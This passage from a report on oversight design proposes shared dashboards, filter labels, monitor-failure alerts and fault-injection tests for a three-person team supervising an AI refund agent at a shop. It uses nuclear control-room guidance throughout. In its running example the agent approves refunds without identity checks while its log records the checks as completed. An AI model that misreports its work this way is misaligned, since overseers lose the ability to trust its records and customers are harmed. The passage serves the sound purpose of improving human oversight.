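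The threshold is still one half if the displays are not independent. If r is the probability that both are wrong, the chance of an unnoticed error is 2(q − r)(1 − c) + r, which is less than q whenever c is above one half and the displays are not always wrong together. The benefit shrinks as r grows. Suppose each display is wrong on 2% of days, the team notices 90% of differences, and half of each display's errors also affect the other. The team then misses 12 errors in 1,000 days, compared with about 4 if the displays were independent.

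A more important assumption is that misleading one person does as much harm as misleading both. This was roughly true on flight 294, where the misled pilot was at the controls. At the shop, either person can stop refunds alone, so it may be enough for one of them to see the correct figure. If misleading one person does a fraction w of the harm of misleading both, two displays are better when c exceeds 1 − 1/(2w). For w = 3/4, the threshold falls to one third. If w is less than one half, two displays are better even if nobody compares them.

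The formula also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the team can resolve any difference it notices. At the shop, someone would have to read a sample of the conversations to find out which count was wrong. Finally, the formula applies only to two displays of the same information, so it does not cover the figures for conversation length, refunds and complaints, which were all correct and misleading only when people read them separately.

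The calculation depends more on the sources than on the number of screens, since a single screen can show both counts and the difference between them. The best design for the shop is therefore probably a common core with role panels and a comparator whose warnings appear in the core. By the estimates above, it would take about 63 minutes a week.

### What nuclear control rooms suggest about the core

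The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) to assess nuclear power plants. The guidelines include a chapter on group-view displays, which let several people see the same information at once, on a large wall screen or on smaller screens in different places.

According to the chapter, control room staff can lose track of each other's work when computers replace large panels. At a panel, a supervisor could often tell which step an operator had reached from where the operator was standing. At a computer, operators see only part of the plant at a time, and two of them can work on the same control without fully realising it. An AI oversight team has always worked at computers, so it has the same limited view and the same risk of overlapping work.

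NRC recommends that a group-view display contain information that several people need for their tasks. The same figures should also be available in each person's own work area, and nobody should be able to change the common display in a way that makes it less useful to others. If one person wants more detail, it should open on that person's screen.

An overview should also show small but important changes that have not yet reached an alarm limit. The shop needs this because all three of its figures are within their normal ranges, so three green lights would hide the fault. The core could show how far each figure has moved and when the change began. NRC also wants overviews to help people discover problems while they are looking for something else, which is hard if the screen shows only that everything is normal.

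Not everything belongs in the core. NRC advises putting few objects on an overview, and omitting the overview if people already have adequate access to the information and the display would distract them.

This advice comes from specialists and has little direct evidence behind it. The NRC bases its group-view criteria on a single technical report from 1996 and does not treat them as requirements. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, note that little has been documented about how overview displays affect performance. *Overview of Displays for nuclear control rooms* suggests that overview displays help a crew reach common ground, but it reports concerns about their readability and consistency and warns of weaknesses in its own procedure.

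### Making filters and colleagues' views visible

People should be able to see when their view is filtered. Suppose the compliance officer's page hides every conversation marked "identity confirmed", to leave more time for the doubtful ones. It would hide all 72 refunds made without a check, because the filter relies on the agent's faulty log. The decluttering rule on flight 294 had a similar flaw. A line at the top of the page could read "1,052 refunds hidden because the agent's log shows a completed check". The officer would then know how many refunds were hidden and that the filter relied on the agent's log, and could open a few of the hidden conversations.

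NRC recommends labelling displays that hide data, alerting the user if the hidden data change significantly, and providing a quick way to restore them. It also distinguishes suppressed alarms, which operators can still call up, from filtered alarms, which they cannot. Designers should filter alarms only if they can show that the alarms have no operational significance. Readers of an AI-written summary with no link to the original records cannot recover what it omits, so by this standard it should omit only what could not matter to them.

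People also need an easy way to look at a colleague's page. Stefik and colleagues proposed live miniatures, which they called stamps, of the windows that others were using. A stamp would flicker when somebody changed the window's contents, and a bar along its edge would darken as changes built up. Someone who opened the window could highlight the recent changes on their own screen without disturbing anyone else.

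At the shop, each person's page could have two stamp-sized icons at the bottom, one for each colleague's page. The finance lead's icon would darken as the number of refunds moved away from its usual level, giving the others a small reason to look. Clicking it would open a read-only copy of the finance lead's page, with customers' personal details removed.

Stefik and colleagues also considered giving each subgroup its own "room", with an overview room from which people could watch all the others. They expected rooms to suit larger groups better but to isolate people more, since people would have to leave their own room to see what others were doing. Stamps therefore seem preferable for a team of three. Another proposal was a pointer that would open the same window on everyone's screen and let each person return afterwards to what they had been doing. The finance lead could use it to show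 everyone the refund total, and each person would know that the others could see it too.

These proposals came from several months of using an earlier version of the software, and the designers had not yet tested them. Everyone was also in one room, where a person could ask what a colleague was doing.

### Broken monitors and open questions

If a monitoring tool fails, everyone who relies on it should find out. The NRC recommends sending details of equipment faults to maintenance staff, and also telling operators if a fault affects how they should respond. Operators should get a message about how the fault affects their work and what to do, without the technical detail. FirstEnergy's operators received no such message in 2003. At the shop, all three pages might show "No identity-service data since 02:00. Do not rely on the number of checks. Approve refunds over $100 by hand."

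The dashboard should also show when a monitor has failed. NRC gives the example of an alarm light whose flashing mechanism fails before anyone has acknowledged the alarm. The light should stay on, because a dark light would suggest that nothing was wrong. Similarly, if the identity service stops sending data, the dashboard should not keep showing its last count as though it were current. NRC suggests marking safety data as valid, invalid or not yet validated.

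Simple tests of an alarm system normally take place once a shift. Every morning, the shop could have a test customer ask for a refund without confirming a code, and show everyone whether the agent refused. This would catch an agent that had stopped checking identities altogether, but it would catch the invented fault only if the test customer claimed the code had not arrived. The team should therefore vary the script.

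Questions between colleagues should stay visible until somebody answers them. Over Iraq, the surveillance officer's arrow disappeared after a minute whether or not anyone had dealt with it. The NRC recommends that unacknowledged alarms, acknowledged alarms, and alarms whose cause has gone each look different. If an unacknowledged alarm is on a page the operator is not viewing, the system should show where to find it.

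Someone can acknowledge a question without answering it, so the core could show each question's status. If the finance lead asks "Why are refunds up?", the question could appear first as unclaimed, then with the name of the person looking into it, and finally with the answer. Stefik and colleagues found it useful to show everyone which items a person had selected for deletion before deleting them. Similarly, a question could turn grey on every screen for a day before it closed, so that a colleague with better information could object.

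This safeguard can fail if the team opens questions faster than it closes them. If it opens five a week and closes four, it will have 52 open questions after a year, and people will stop reading them. Someone has to be responsible for the oldest ones. Gaube and colleagues mention that a compliance officer may monitor the communication between frontline operators and developers, and the shop could give this job to its compliance officer.

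### A regular exchange of odd findings

None of these features helps much with facts that nobody has turned into a figure. The shop could therefore hold a regular meeting where each person reports the oddest thing they have seen, which might also have helped the bank. At 15 minutes a week for three people, the meeting would bring the recommended design's total to about 108 minutes a week, more than the identical view would take.

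The meeting should cover unexpected improvements as well as problems. The compliance officer's most useful observation might be that complaints about missing codes have stopped since Monday. If the engineer knows that the phone network still loses as many messages as before, they have reason to ask what happened to the customers who didn't get a code. The total of 124 complaints would not have prompted that question.

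People may also find their work more interesting if they can discuss it. Faas and colleagues warn that monitoring an AI system for long periods can be monotonous, and that overseers need to stay motivated. But if the meeting produces nothing for months, people will probably start skipping it or bring something trivial. Reviewing a past fault now and then might help keep the meeting useful.

### How to test the design

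The shop can test its dashboard by replaying recorded weeks with faults added to the data. Working on a copy of the data protects customers and keeps the team from dismissing a real warning as a test. Each fault should leave traces in at least two roles' views, but no single trace should be enough to reveal it. To check this, the organiser can first show each altered view to someone who does that role's job but is not on the team. If that person finds the fault without help, the fault can't be used to test whether the team can combine its information.

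The team then works through the week as usual. At unannounced moments, the organiser pauses the replay, hides the screens and questions each member privately.

| Question | Problem that a wrong answer may reveal |
|---|---|
| What has changed on your page since Monday? | The person has missed something in their own view |
| Which version of the agent is live? | Members disagree on something they all need to know |
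| How many refunds had an identity check, and how do you know? | The person trusts a source without knowing where its figures come from |
| What can the finance lead see that you cannot? | The person does not know how the views differ |
| Who is looking into the rise in refunds? | Everyone thinks somebody else is doing it |
| What do you expect to happen next week? | The person has seen the figures but not understood them |

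The organiser should compare the answers with the data as well as with each other, since all three people may wrongly say that the agent checked all 1,052 customers.

The questions may help the team, because someone who has just answered a question about refunds will probably look at refunds more closely. The organiser should therefore also pause in weeks without a fault and ask about things that are working normally. In some weeks with a fault, the organiser should not pause at all, to find out whether the team notices the problem unprompted.

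NRC recommends trials of this general kind for tasks in which several people share displays or one person combines information from several displays. It warns against measuring only the final result. As their workload increases, operators switch to methods that take less effort and neglect their less important goals, so their main results may still look good. The shop should include its busiest week of the year in the test, and record whether people still open their colleagues' pages and answer one another's questions.

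A handful of faults is too few to choose between designs. If a team finds three of ten faults with one design and six of ten with another, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. With 12 of 40 and 24 of 40, it would occur only about 1% of the time. But people who go through 40 faults will come to expect them, so it would be better to spread the tests over several teams or many months.

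The same method can estimate c. The organiser makes one of two displays wrong and counts how often anyone notices. If the team notices 12 out of 20 times, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the shop still wouldn't know whether the second display was worth having. If the team notices 16 out of 20 times, the range is 56% to 94%, and the second display probably helps.

People outside the design team should invent the faults, preferably basing them on real incidents. The designers would tend to choose faults they had already thought of, which their core and comparator are most likely to catch.
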